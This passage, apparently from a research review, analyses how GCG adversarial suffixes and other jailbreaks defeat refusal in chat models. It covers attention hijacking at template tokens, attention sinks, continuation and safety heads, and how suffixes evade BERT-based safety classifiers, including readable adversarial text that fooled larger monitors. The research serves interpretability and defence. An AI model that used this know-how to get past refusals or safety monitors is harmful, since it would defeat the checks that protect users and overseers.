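A knockout sets $s_{j,i}$ to minus infinity for chosen pairs of tokens, which makes their attention weights zero. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the pairs in which a template token attends to a suffix token. This is a much narrower change than deleting the suffix, because the suffix stays in the prompt and the answer tokens can still attend to it.

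Cutting this one path made nearly every previously successful attack fail. The suffix's influence on the answer therefore depends heavily on a few tokens that the attacker does not write and that have no meaning of their own.

That result alone would fit the simplest form of context contamination, in which a suffix matters only because it produces the agreeable opening. The template tokens come immediately before the first word of the response, so blocking the suffix there might just stop the model from writing "Sure". To check this, the team prefilled the agreeable opening and blocked the suffix again. If only the opening mattered, the block should have made no difference. For most suffixes, it still undid over 60% of the successful attacks.

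The state of the template tokens keeps influencing the answer even after it has opened with a compliant phrase. This helps explain why a model sometimes promises help and then refuses. If the activations just before the opening still favour refusal, the model may soon stop complying.

Knocking out attention to the suffix also increases attention to everything else, because the weights must sum to one. Suppose a head at the last template token gives 0.6 of its weight to the suffix, 0.1 to the request and 0.3 to other tokens. After the knockout, the request gets 0.25 and the other tokens get 0.75. The knockout therefore removes the suffix's contribution to the head's output and makes the weight on the harmful request two and a half times as large. Either change could bring the refusal back. The result shows that the path is necessary for most attacks, but not whether the suffix works through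 the information it contributes or by reducing attention to other tokens, including the request.

### Restoring a successful state

The team then ran the test in the other direction with activation patching. They took failed attacks, replaced the activations at the template tokens with those from a successful attack, and left the rest of the run unchanged. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

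For most attacks, then, the template tokens pass the tests of both necessity and sufficiency. This makes it unlikely that the suffix acts mainly by some other route, such as the answer's tokens attending to it directly.

The patch has to work to some degree, because the model computes the first word of its answer from the final vector at the last template token. Copying that token's activations far enough up the network therefore copies the prediction of the first word too. The later words are more informative, because the model computes a new vector at each of them and can attend to the whole prompt, including the plainly worded harmful request. In most cases it still continued its answer.

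The patch also copies everything the template tokens hold, so the experiment locates the suffix's effect precisely but does not identify its content. The copied state could contain a weaker refusal signal, a stronger push towards "Sure", or both.

### The dominance score

To measure how much of the template tokens' input comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that attention is a sum. For any stretch of text $T$, such as the suffix or the request, one can add up its part of $Y^{(\ell)}_j$, the vector that attention adds at token $j$ in layer $\ell$, across all heads $h$:

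$$Y^{(\ell)}_{T \to j} = \sum_{h} \sum_{i \in T} A^{(\ell,h)}_{j,i}\, W^{(\ell,h)}_O W^{(\ell,h)}_V\, x^{(\ell)}_i$$

The dominance score compares this part with the whole vector $Y^{(\ell)}_j$. It measures how far the part extends along the direction of the whole:

$$D^{(\ell)}_{T} = \frac{\big\langle Y^{(\ell)}_{T \to j},\; Y^{(\ell)}_{j} \big\rangle}{\big\lVert Y^{(\ell)}_{j} \big\rVert^2}$$

Written like this, the scores for all the stretches of a prompt add up to one. A small example uses vectors with two numbers in place of thousands:

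| Source of the contribution | Vector | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (7, 3) | 0.7 |
| Request | (1, −2) | 0.1 |
| Everything else | (2, −1) | 0.2 |
| Total written by attention | (10, 0) | 1.0 |

The request's vector is more than two units long, but its component along the total is only one unit, and the suffix cancels the rest. A stretch whose vector points against the total gets a negative score.

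The dominance score is a better measure than attention weight because it includes both the weight and the token's transformed vector. A token with a large weight can still add almost nothing to the head's output if that vector is short.

GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other texts that the team appended to requests, and the instruction's share almost vanished. Any text placed between the request and the template tokens will take some share, but the comparison shows that GCG suffixes took an abnormally large one.

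The score covers only one layer's attention update. The residual stream at the template token also contains the output of earlier layers and of the MLP blocks. A request with a share near zero at layer 20 may still have contributed to the residual stream at layer 5.

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) independently found a similar shift, using plain attention weights and larger models. They measured the attention weight that the last prompt token gives to the harmful request, divided by the weight it gives when the request stands alone. They ran GCG on 100 harmful requests for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The ratio also fell in the other three models.

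An unoptimised suffix already reduced attention to the request by about a fifth, presumably just by being there. The search then removed more than half of the remaining attention without making the suffix longer, so dilution by length can explain only the first reduction.

Hu and colleagues found that the request also lost attention in other attacks, including AutoDAN, which refines readable jailbreak prompts, and a method that fills the context with examples of compliance. They masked random parts of finished jailbreaks and found that the more text they left intact, the more often the attacks worked and the less attention the request received. GCG is therefore not the only jailbreak that draws attention away from the request, but Ben-Tov and colleagues' evidence suggests that it does so to an unusual degree.

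### Suffixes that work on many requests

Some suffixes work on a handful of requests and others on hundreds. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this breadth universality, and found that more universal suffixes hijacked more strongly. At layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, the correlation between universality and hijacking strength was 0.55 (interval 0.47 to 0.62).

That interval is about as wide as one would expect from 300 independent observations, the number of separate GCG runs. If all 1,200 suffixes were independent, it would be narrower, roughly 0.51 to 0.59. The relationship looks solid for this model, but with a correlation of 0.55, there could still be many suffixes that hijack strongly and fail, or hijack weakly and succeed, so other factors evidently also affect how well a suffix works.

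The two might go together for a fairly simple reason. Normally the state of the template tokens depends on what the user asked. If those tokens attend almost entirely to a suffix that is the same in every prompt, their state will also be much the same in every prompt, and should affect each request in a similar way. A suffix that leaves more of the attention on the request would have more varied results. This would also fit Ball and colleagues' finding that their most successful suffixes pushed hardest against the refusal direction.

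Correlation can't rule out that some other property makes a suffix both dominant and effective. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore intervened on the hijacking, and the same insight can be used to strengthen attacks as well as weaken them. Their defence reduces the strongest contributions to the template tokens. On a test set where 60% of the attacks succeeded without the defence, it cut the success rate to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models and made them slightly less useful on ordinary tasks.

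The 60% success rate comes from how the team mixed successful and failed attacks in the test set, so it doesn't estimate how often GCG works. The relative reductions, which range from 60% to 85%, are more informative. The small losses in usefulness also matter, because a clumsy intervention can lower attack success just by making the model incoherent. The models could still do ordinary work after the damping, so it seems to have removed something that the attacks needed and that ordinary answers mostly do not.

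Hu and colleagues also built a defence, but it is harder to interpret as evidence of how the attack works. It sharpens the attention that each token gives to the prompt, making large weights larger and small ones smaller. In the worst case, this increases attention to the suffix. If three tokens have weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the 0.6 belongs to the suffix, squaring and rescaling them gives about 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. Hu and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that sharpening may restore attention to the request in some cases, but in others may concentrate it so heavily on the suffix that the model loses track of the harmful topic. Either effect would lower the attack's success rate, but only restored attention to the request would support the idea that the attack had worked by drawing attention away from it.

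### Adversarial tokens before the request

GCG can also optimise a string placed before the request instead of after it. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested this on five open models with 100 harmful requests, using GPT-4 to judge the answers.

| Attack success rate | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
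| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

The prefixes worked about as well as the suffixes overall, but the attention patterns were quite different. In successful suffix attacks on Llama 2, the later layers attended more to the adversarial tokens, as we would expect from hijacking. In successful prefix attacks, most layers attended more to the harmful request. Eddoubi and colleagues saw the same trend in the other models, and concluded that explanations based on attention depend on where the adversarial tokens are.

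This is a serious objection to the claim that jailbreaks in general work by taking attention away from the request. It is a weaker objection to hijacking as an explanation of how suffixes work, partly because the two studies measured different things. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged raw attention weights at the tokens of the target answer, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions at the template tokens, before the model had begun to answer. An adversarial prefix might still dominate at the template tokens.

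Unlike a suffix, a prefix can alter the activations of the request itself, because every token of the request can attend to it. The model could then attend closely to the request and still receive a distorted version of it. Eddoubi and colleagues found that attention to the prefix was higher in earlier layers than in later ones, which would fit this indirect route, though they did not trace it. "Context contamination" would therefore describe a prefix more literally than a suffix.

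One of their transfer results suggests that a single string may be able to use both routes. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests when placed after the request. When the researchers also tried the same strings before the request and counted success in either position, the figure rose to 73%. So for about half the requests, the string worked only before the request, a position the search had not optimised it for. Vicuna is an easy target, and the gain was usually small on better-defended models.

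### Attention sinks

It is not obvious why a suffix made of fragments and punctuation would draw the model's attention. One explanation involves attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large amount of attention even when they mean little. Language models have these sinks with or without an attacker. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe how the first token of a text acts as a sink. They found sinks in both small and large models, and found that they emerge during pretraining.

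The usual explanation for sinks is that attention weights must sum to one. A head that looks for something specific, such as a name earlier in the sentence, still has to put its weight somewhere when the text contains no name. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes sinks as places to park unused attention. A model that loses them can break down. When software deleted the oldest tokens of a long conversation to save memory, the output turned to gibberish, and keeping the first four tokens prevented this.

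*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 ICML paper, found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced attack success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a rise of 276% would take a success rate of 10% to about 38%, and a fall of 84% would take 50% to 8%.

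The success rate rose and fell as the researchers increased and decreased the influence of the sinks, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The pattern also held across several models and several suffix-based attacks, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only GCG.

The paper finds that the sink tokens themselves disturb the residual stream along the refusal direction, and that these disturbances add up across layers until the stream is less aligned with refusal. On this account, the suffix draws attention away from the request and also writes something that counts against refusing. If the sink tokens took attention but wrote little, the suffix could succeed only by crowding out the request.

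This fits measurements by Yin and colleagues, who split each attention head's contribution to the refusal signal into a part from the harmful request and a part from the attack text. In the heads that attacks suppress, the request's part was close to the average for harmless prompts, but the attack text's part was typically about one and a half standard deviations below that average. If the attack text had only displaced the request, its part would probably have been near the average too.

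The attack text raised the contribution of their other group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, to the refusal signal by about as much as it lowered the first group's. Some of this contrast comes from the method, since Yin and colleagues sorted the heads by whether attacks lowered or raised their output. But the sorting does not guarantee their finding that the attack text caused the change in both groups. Their sample mixes GCG with several other kinds of attack, so the figures may not hold for suffixes alone.

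Sinks originate in pretraining, so if the suffix exploits them, a product of pretraining has defeated safety training. This does not show that language modelling took priority over safety. The competing-objectives hypothesis requires a tendency to continue text that outweighs refusal, whereas a sink is a by-product of how attention divides its weight and does not itself favour "Sure" over "I cannot". A suffix that used sinks to disable refusal would be exploiting the architecture rather than putting one learned habit ahead of another.

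### Whether the refusal signal ever forms

The tracing experiments are good evidence that the refusal process never properly starts. Refusal seems to form at the template tokens, at least in some cases, and under a strong suffix these tokens receive almost no information directly from the request. Arditi and colleagues had already found that the heads that write the refusal signal shift their attention from the request to the suffix. Once they stop drawing on the harmful words, these heads have little input that would lead them to write a refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues found that refusals become much rarer without the template tokens, which supports the same conclusion.

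Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes strengthen prefilled attacks, so a suffix must do more than force an agreeable start. A missing refusal signal would explain the extra effect well, because a model without that signal in its template tokens would be less likely to return to refusing after the opening.

In the decomposition from the training formula, this would be a smaller reward term. Safety training would contribute less than usual, so the model's ordinary tendency to answer would be enough to produce a response. It also resembles mismatched generalisation, though here the model has learned to refuse the request and can read it. The suffix stops the relevant information from reaching the tokens where the model would act on it.

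### The model still answers the request

A successful jailbreak answers the user's specific question, so information about the request must reach the answer whatever happens at the template tokens.

The request could still influence the answer in two ways. The knockout and the dominance score concern only the template tokens, so each token of the answer can attend to the request directly. The suffix could also carry information about the request, because its tokens come after the request and can attend to it. By the time the template tokens attend to the suffix, its vectors may contain a good deal of information about the topic. The dominance score counts all of that as the suffix's contribution, so a share near zero for the request doesn't show that the template tokens lack information about it.

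Some attacks fail because too little of the request gets through. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that very long suffixes often made a model answer an unrelated request. These suffixes had the lowest success rate, even though the model was less likely to open with "Sure" at some other suffix lengths. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024) describes GCG attacks that got past refusal but produced irrelevant or empty answers, and suggests that added tokens distract the model from the harmful content. An effective suffix apparently has to keep the request away from whatever part of the model produces refusal while leaving it available to whatever part writes the answer. GCG's target restates the request, so it would favour suffixes that do this.

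The direct route leaves open the possibility that language modelling and safety compete later in the response. By the second sentence of a harmful answer, the model can attend to both the plain request and the harmful text it has already written. It could recognise the harm and stop, but it usually continues. Qi and colleagues' prefilling experiments, which used no suffix, suggest that this is largely because the model tends to continue existing text. Language modelling may therefore explain much of the model's compliance after the opening, once the suffix has weakened its refusal.

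Some of the refusal signal also remains during successful attacks, since Yin and colleagues' middle-layer heads kept writing it. It isn't clear whether something outweighed these heads or whether later layers just didn't use their output.

Under the testable form of the competing-objectives hypothesis, language modelling overcomes a refusal that is about as strong as usual. The hijacking results show little sign of such an even contest at the template tokens, and look more like a refusal that has lost most of its input. They don't settle the question, because the dominance score measures how much the suffix contributes to the update, not whether that contribution favours compliance. A suffix that supplied 70% of the update could be adding information that favours compliance or information that has no bearing on it.

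A fairly simple experiment would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could give the model a harmful request with no suffix and stop the template tokens from attending to the request, while still letting the answer's tokens attend to it. If the model then complied about as often as it does under GCG, crowding out the request would be a sufficient explanation. If it still refused, or gave a vague, noncommittal answer, the suffix must also be adding something that promotes an answer, and the parts of the network that respond to that addition would be the place to look for a drive to continue.

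## Intervention experiments on continuation heads and safety heads

Some of a chat model's attention heads may promote continuing the text, and if so, removing them should make jailbreaks fail. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for such heads, and for heads that oppose them, in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether continuation and refusal compete.

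The jailbreak uses a short cue that promises a step-by-step guide and ends with the word "First". The control prompt puts this cue at the end of the user's message, before the chat template tokens. The jailbreak prompt puts it after those tokens, where the model's answer begins, so the jailbreak is a form of prefilling with a fixed opening.

When the cue was inside the user's turn, LLaMA complied with no requests from any of three benchmarks. Moving the cue to the start of the answer raised its compliance to 16% on AdvBench, 26% on JailbreakBench and 58% on MaliciousInstruct. Qwen complied with some requests even when the cue was inside the user's turn. Moving the cue raised its compliance by more than 30 percentage points on several benchmarks, reaching 68% on MaliciousInstruct.

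### Finding and labelling the heads

Deng and colleagues first searched for important heads with path patching, a relative of activation patching that tests one head at a time. They describe taking the control run, which ends in a refusal, and overwriting one head's activation with its activation from the jailbreak run. Let $P_{\mathrm{cl}}$, $P_{*}$ and $P_{\mathrm{pt}}$ be the next-token probabilities in the control, jailbreak and patched runs. The score for a head is

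$$\Delta_{\mathrm{patch}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{cl}}\,\|\,P_{*}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{cl}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{pt}})$$

They interpret a large positive score as a sign that patching the head moves the output back towards refusal.

The formula doesn't fit the procedure described in the paper. Suppose the control and jailbreak predictions are 2 units apart. Patching an inert head leaves the control run unchanged, so the second divergence is zero and the head scores 2, the highest possible score. A head that reproduced the jailbreak's prediction by itself would score 0. The formula makes sense if activations are patched from the control run into the jailbreak run, because an inert head then scores 0 and a head that fully restores the refusal scores 2. In the paper's results, most heads have little effect and some score below zero. This suggests that the team patched from control to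 jailbreak but described the reverse.

The choice of prompts causes a separate problem. The control prompt ends with the template tokens, so the model predicts the first word of an answer, whereas the jailbreak prompt ends with the cue, so the model predicts a word in the middle of a sentence. Those predictions would differ even for a harmless request, so a head that only tracks whether a sentence is under way could get a high score.

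In LLaMA, the strongest effects were in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The patching only identified candidate heads, however, so Deng and colleagues ran a second experiment to label them. They took the ten most important heads, set the output of each to zero while the model answered jailbreak prompts, and measured the attack success rate. They called a head a safety head if the rate rose and a continuation head if it fell.

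### Amplifying and removing heads

They then multiplied the output $h$ of selected heads by a number $w$, so that $h' = w\,h$. Setting $w$ to 0 removes a head's contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 5 multiplies it by five. The results for LLaMA with three heads scaled at a time were as follows.

| Attack success rate | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Heads unchanged | 16.0% | 58% |
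| Safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4% | 16% |
| Continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2% | 92% |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 75% |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 44% |
| Random heads removed | 15.6% | 58% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak comes from a conflict between the model's tendency to continue text and its safety training. The intervention results fit this explanation, but part of the pattern follows from how they labelled the heads. They define a continuation head as one whose removal lowers attack success, so amplifying it must raise attack success unless the effect changes direction at some point.

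The direction of both scaling results was predictable from the labels, so the scaling test mainly adds information about their size. On AdvBench, removing the three continuation heads lowers the log-odds of success by 0.41. If the log-odds change linearly with $w$, raising $w$ from 1 to 5 should increase them by four times as much, bringing the success rate to about 50%. The measured rate was 64.2%. For the safety heads, the same calculation gives a rate below 1%, and the measured rate was 4.4%. This rough calculation assumes that the removal and scaling tests used the same three heads.

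*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) multiplied the outputs of causally important heads by 0.5, 1.5 and 2 and found only weak, inconsistent changes in how often the model complied with jailbreaks, though removing such heads completely had a much larger effect. The prediction could therefore have failed, so the steady response to scaling that Deng and colleagues found is a real result about their heads. But a fivefold amplification probably gives the later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, so the 64.2% shows the effect these heads can have under that amplification rather than their effect in an ordinary jailbreak.

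Removing heads gives better evidence about the ordinary jailbreak, and in those experiments the continuation heads look less important. With three of them removed, the success rate on AdvBench was still 70% of what it had been. Removing three safety heads changed the log-odds by 1.0, compared with 0.41 for the continuation heads. On MaliciousInstruct the two effects were closer, at 0.78 and 0.56. A contest account predicts that a jailbreak should lose most of its effect without the parts of the model that favour continuing, and these results only partly support that. However, the model has 1,024 heads, so others may also contribute to continuation.

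The team also used the same three benchmarks to label the heads and to test them. Picking the heads with the most consistent effects on a set of requests tends to exaggerate their effects on that set. Labelling the heads on one benchmark and testing them on another would avoid this.

### Comparison with random heads

The comparison with random heads settles some of these doubts. Removing random heads barely changed the success rate, averaged over three groups, so the selected heads matter more than typical ones. The ranking therefore can't have picked out inert heads, even if the printed formula suggests it would.

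A steering method built on the two groups of heads gave a clearer result. It amplifies safety heads and continuation heads threefold and uses the contrast between them to move the output towards refusal. On MaliciousInstruct, steering cut LLaMA's attack success rate from 58% to 10%, while the same method with random heads cut it only to 53%. Deng and colleagues chose the strength of the contrast after trying four values on the benchmarks they report, so the 10% figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. But even the least effective of the four values gave 28%, so the choice of heads clearly matters.

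Comparing continuation heads with random heads is a fairly weak test, because most heads in the model have little effect on this behaviour. A head that carried the topic of the request, or one that suppressed refusal directly, would also have more effect than a random head, so the comparison doesn't show that a continuation head promotes continuation. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need a control group of heads that matter just as much to the model's answers but for another known reason.

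The short answers also limit what the success rates mean. Deng and colleagues stopped every answer after 32 tokens, reasoning that refusing and continuing both show up early. A model that started to comply and then refused after the cut-off could therefore count as jailbroken. In one example, Qwen with amplified continuation heads was asked for a racist website and had only recommended common website builders by the cut-off. That is a continuation, but it is too short to show whether the model would have gone on to give much harmful help.

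### Recognising harm in LLaMA, refusing in Qwen

The safety heads did different things in the two models. Earlier work had found that recognising harm and refusing are distinct signals. To separate them, Deng and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it was illegal or harmful. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No", so a model that recognised harm had to say "Yes" rather than refuse.

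| Harmful requests labelled "Yes" | Heads removed | Unchanged | Amplified fourfold | Amplified fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 51.5% | 89.0% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.1% | 97.1% | 57.1% | 44.6% |

LLaMA missed nearly half of the harmful requests without its safety heads, and very few when the heads were amplified. Amplification also made it call more harmless requests harmful, but at most 2% of them, so the heads do not just favour the word "Yes". Removing Qwen's safety heads had no effect on recognition, but amplifying them made the model say "No" to requests it had called harmful. Deng and colleagues infer that LLaMA's safety heads mainly recognise harm, while Qwen's mainly carry out the refusal.

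The inference about LLaMA is stronger than the one about Qwen, because removing the heads directly damaged LLaMA's recognition. The inference about Qwen depends on making a few heads four or five times as strong, which could produce "No" either by increasing the push to refuse or by disrupting the model more generally. Harmless requests can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because Qwen already answered "No" to all of them.

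This difference matters to the idea that continuation and safety compete. In Qwen, the safety heads carry out refusals, so if there is a contest, continuation overrides the refusal itself. In LLaMA, the safety heads help identify the request as harmful. Reducing their contribution weakens the basis for refusing, which resembles a failure to recognise harm more than a refusal being overridden. Both kinds are called "safety heads" because the label depends only on attack success.

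### Continuing text or complying with harm

The label "continuation head" has the same weakness. A head is given the label because of its effect on harmful requests, not on ordinary text. A general drive to continue text should also help the model finish a recipe or a news story, so removing the heads that produce it should make the model worse at predicting such text. If removing them only reduced harmful compliance, the heads would have a narrower function than their name implies.

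A model can continue a sentence and still refuse the request. After the cue, which ends in "First", LLaMA sometimes went on with "it's important to understand that" and explained why the request was unethical. Language modelling favours a grammatical next word after "First", but something else has to make that word the start of harmful instructions.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* found heads that seem to have the narrower function. Removing carefully chosen heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks, so they would count as continuation heads under Deng and colleagues' rule, but the model's behaviour on harmless requests stayed mostly intact.

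Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found something similar in individual weights. They estimated how much each weight helps a model produce harmful answers, using

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,W_{ij}\,\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}\,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log probability of a harmful answer. A negative value means that setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely. The researchers took the weights with the strongest effect, excluded any that were also important for harmless tasks, and set the rest to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights.

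Pruning made harmful answers much rarer under every jailbreak tested, and the models kept most of their general abilities. A pruned model would go back to refusing even after a prefilled harmful opening. With refusal also disabled, the model often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. So pruning had done more than make refusals more likely, and the model could still handle ordinary language without being able to reliably produce a useful harmful answer.

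Pruning also reduced the success of GCG suffixes on Llama-3.1-8B. The average score for how harmful and useful the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.286 to 0.002. The attack therefore depended on weights that specifically support harmful answers. However, if the suffixes came from a search on the unpruned model, some of the drop may have occurred because pruning changed the network they were fitted to. The pruned models also refused more requests in general, including some harmless questions about money, and more frequent refusals alone could defeat many suffixes.

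These results count against a general drive to continue as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out such a drive. The method spares the weights that matter for harmless tasks, so it could not have pruned a general drive. Orgad and colleagues say that producing harmful answers must also involve general language-modelling components. Besides language modelling and safety, they add a third possible factor, a mechanism specific to complying with harmful requests. This mechanism was much easier to separate from other abilities in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions, so it is not simply left over from pretraining.

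Scherbakov and colleagues' steering against GCG also left ordinary behaviour largely unchanged. Models steered away from the unsafe concepts still answered harmless requests, refusing at most 0.6% of them on safety grounds. If the suffixes had worked by strengthening a general willingness to answer, reversing their effect would probably have made the models refuse more harmless requests.

### From a prefilled cue to an optimised suffix

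The main gap in Deng and colleagues' evidence is that they never tested an adversarial suffix. They count adversarial suffixes among continuation-triggered attacks in their introduction, but leave them to future work in their limitations section.

Deng and colleagues did not test adversarial suffixes, and their jailbreak also puts its text in a different place. A suffix comes before the chat template tokens, inside the user's turn. They used that position as their control condition, and the cue never worked there on LLaMA. Their jailbreak begins after the tokens where refusal seems to form, so it skips the step that a suffix has to influence. The results may describe what happens once a suffix has produced an agreeable opening, but they give little evidence about how it produces one.

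No published study appears to have repeated the labelling with optimised suffixes. The closest work, by Yin and colleagues, pools GCG with other attacks. To test whether suppressing certain early heads is enough to cause a jailbreak, they gave two Llama models harmful requests with no attack and pushed the output of those heads against the refusal direction.

Pushing just eight heads in the group raised the success rate from about zero to 95.0% on Llama 3 and 81.6% on Llama 2. Pushing the whole group (21 heads in Llama 3 and 20 in Llama 2) raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%, while the same push on equally many random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. The answers stayed coherent and on topic, so the intervention doesn't seem to have broken the models.

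These jailbreaks did not require amplifying a continuation head. Once a few heads stopped supporting refusal, the models' ordinary tendency to answer was sufficient, as it was when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction. But the intervention was stronger than removing the heads' output, because it subtracted a fixed amount along the refusal direction instead of setting the output to zero. A successful attack might have a weaker effect on these heads. Yin and colleagues claim only that suppressing the heads is sufficient for a jailbreak, and they leave open whether real attacks also work in other ways.

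Yin and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues' either, because the two teams studied mostly different parts of the same model. In Llama 2, Yin and colleagues analysed layers 0 to 14, stopping at the layer where they measured the refusal direction. The strongest heads in Deng and colleagues' patching experiment were in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. Both findings could be correct if early heads supply the information a refusal depends on and later heads determine the output. Any competition between continuation heads and safety heads in the later layers would be outside the range Yin and colleagues searched.

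Researchers could test whether suffixes depend on the same heads. They could identify continuation heads using the prefilled cue, then remove them while the model processes a GCG suffix that normally works. If the suffix no longer produced even the agreeable opening, those heads would be part of how it works. If the model still produced that opening but stopped soon afterwards, the heads would matter only for continuing the response.

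### Other jailbreaks and the break before refusal

Two other studies from 2026 traced the internal effects of handwritten jailbreaks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) mapped how features in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat influence one another, and compared the maps for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one jailbreak. Only one measure was significantly associated with jailbreak success: path rerouting, the change in the strongest chains of influence, with a correlation of 0.461. They conclude that jailbreaks route around safety features instead of suppressing them.

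The evidence for this is thin. Only four of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded. The main analysis covered layers 0 to 5, and when Wagle and colleagues extended it to layer 15, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. They attribute this to lower-quality maps in some of the added layers, but two of the layers with the poorest maps were already in the main analysis. When they switched off the three strongest new features in each successful attack, the model still did not refuse in any of the four cases.

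The comparison with harmless prompts also makes the conclusion about safety features unreliable. A request for a cake recipe gives the model no reason to refuse, so it should produce little refusal activity for a jailbreak to suppress. The features that disappear in the comparison may instead represent the topic of the harmless prompt. Testing whether a jailbreak suppresses refusal requires a baseline of harmful requests that the model refuses.

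Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used that baseline in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and measured the difference between the model's internal states for the two. They measured it at the request and at the template tokens that introduce the answer, with and without a role-play prompt around the request. On their scale, 1 means the difference is as strong as it is without the role-play, and 0 means there is no difference.

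When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the difference in the later layers stayed at 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but fell to between 0.09 and 0.14 at the start of the answer, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 there when the model still refused. So the model continued to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had much less influence where refusal forms. This break between recognising harm and refusing resembles what hijacking does to the template tokens. An adversarial suffix would necessarily leave the difference at the request unchanged, because it comes after the request and can't alter the request's states.

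Chowdhury and colleagues also found heads that the role-play depends on. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced the output of three heads in layer 15 with those heads' output on the same prompt without its fictional scenario. On requests they had not used to select the heads, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points (interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the output of random groups of heads did not have this effect. When they did the reverse, adding the scenario's effect on the three heads to a prompt without the scenario, compliance rose by only 20.5 points. The heads were therefore closer to necessary for the jailbreak than sufficient.

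Heads whose role-play output supports compliance are much like continuation heads, except that the role-play heads seem to respond to the scenario. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the role-play heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Transferring the heads' output from "carry out" prompts to "analyse" prompts cut harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But transfers between two wordings of the "analyse" instruction also changed compliance, so the heads' function remains unclear.

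Neither study identified a rival drive to continue. For the role-play study, this is partly a consequence of the measurement. Suppose that the role-play adds the same push towards answering, $c$, to the internal states for both the harmful request, $H$, and its harmless counterpart, $B$. The push then cancels out:

$$(H + c) - (B + c) = H - B$$

A general tendency to continue text would affect harmful and harmless requests alike, so this comparison could miss it entirely. That tendency would not explain why the difference between them shrinks at the start of the answer, because an equal effect on both would leave the difference unchanged.

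## Comparison experiments where the conflict is absent or altered

Text classifiers label text without writing any. They can't continue an answer or refuse a request, so the conflict between language modelling and safety can't arise in them. If suffixes still work on classifiers, a network can be vulnerable to suffixes without this conflict. The conflict could still explain how suffixes work in chat models, because the search for a suffix exploits whatever weakness a network has, and different networks may have different weaknesses.

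### Safety classifiers and decision models

A safety classifier labels text as safe or unsafe, and developers can use one to screen requests before they reach a chat model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) examined how GCG suffixes make four such classifiers give the wrong label. All four belong to the BERT family of models, which are typically pretrained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Their training therefore included some language modelling, but they output only a label.

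The paper used activation patching and a faster method, attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients. It found the same two stages in every classifier. MLP blocks in the early layers first produce a signal, which the paper calls the payload, at the suffix tokens. Attention then carries it to tokens outside the suffix.

The second stage depends on the suffix's keys. In each attention head, token $i$ has a key $k_i$ and token $j$ has a query $q_j$, both of them vectors that the head computes from the token's current state. The raw attention score is

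$$s_{j,i} = \frac{q_j^{\top} k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The better the suffix's keys match the queries of other tokens, the more of the suffix's content those tokens take in.

The paper contrasts this result with the earlier focus on hijacking, but the two accounts are compatible. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's contribution to the chat template tokens, which depends partly on the suffix's keys and could include output from earlier MLP blocks. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* found that suffix tokens in chat models push the residual stream away from refusal, and the classifier study suggests that this push might start in the early MLP blocks. Researchers could check this in a chat model by copying early MLP activations from a failed suffix into a successful one of the same length.

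Separate GCG runs on the classifiers converged on the same small set of MLP neurons. The researchers worked out what these neurons respond to and used that to write readable adversarial text, which also worked on NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times as large. The garbled suffixes had therefore activated interpretable features. The paper describes these features as non-robust, meaning they help predict the label of ordinary text but don't make a request any safer.

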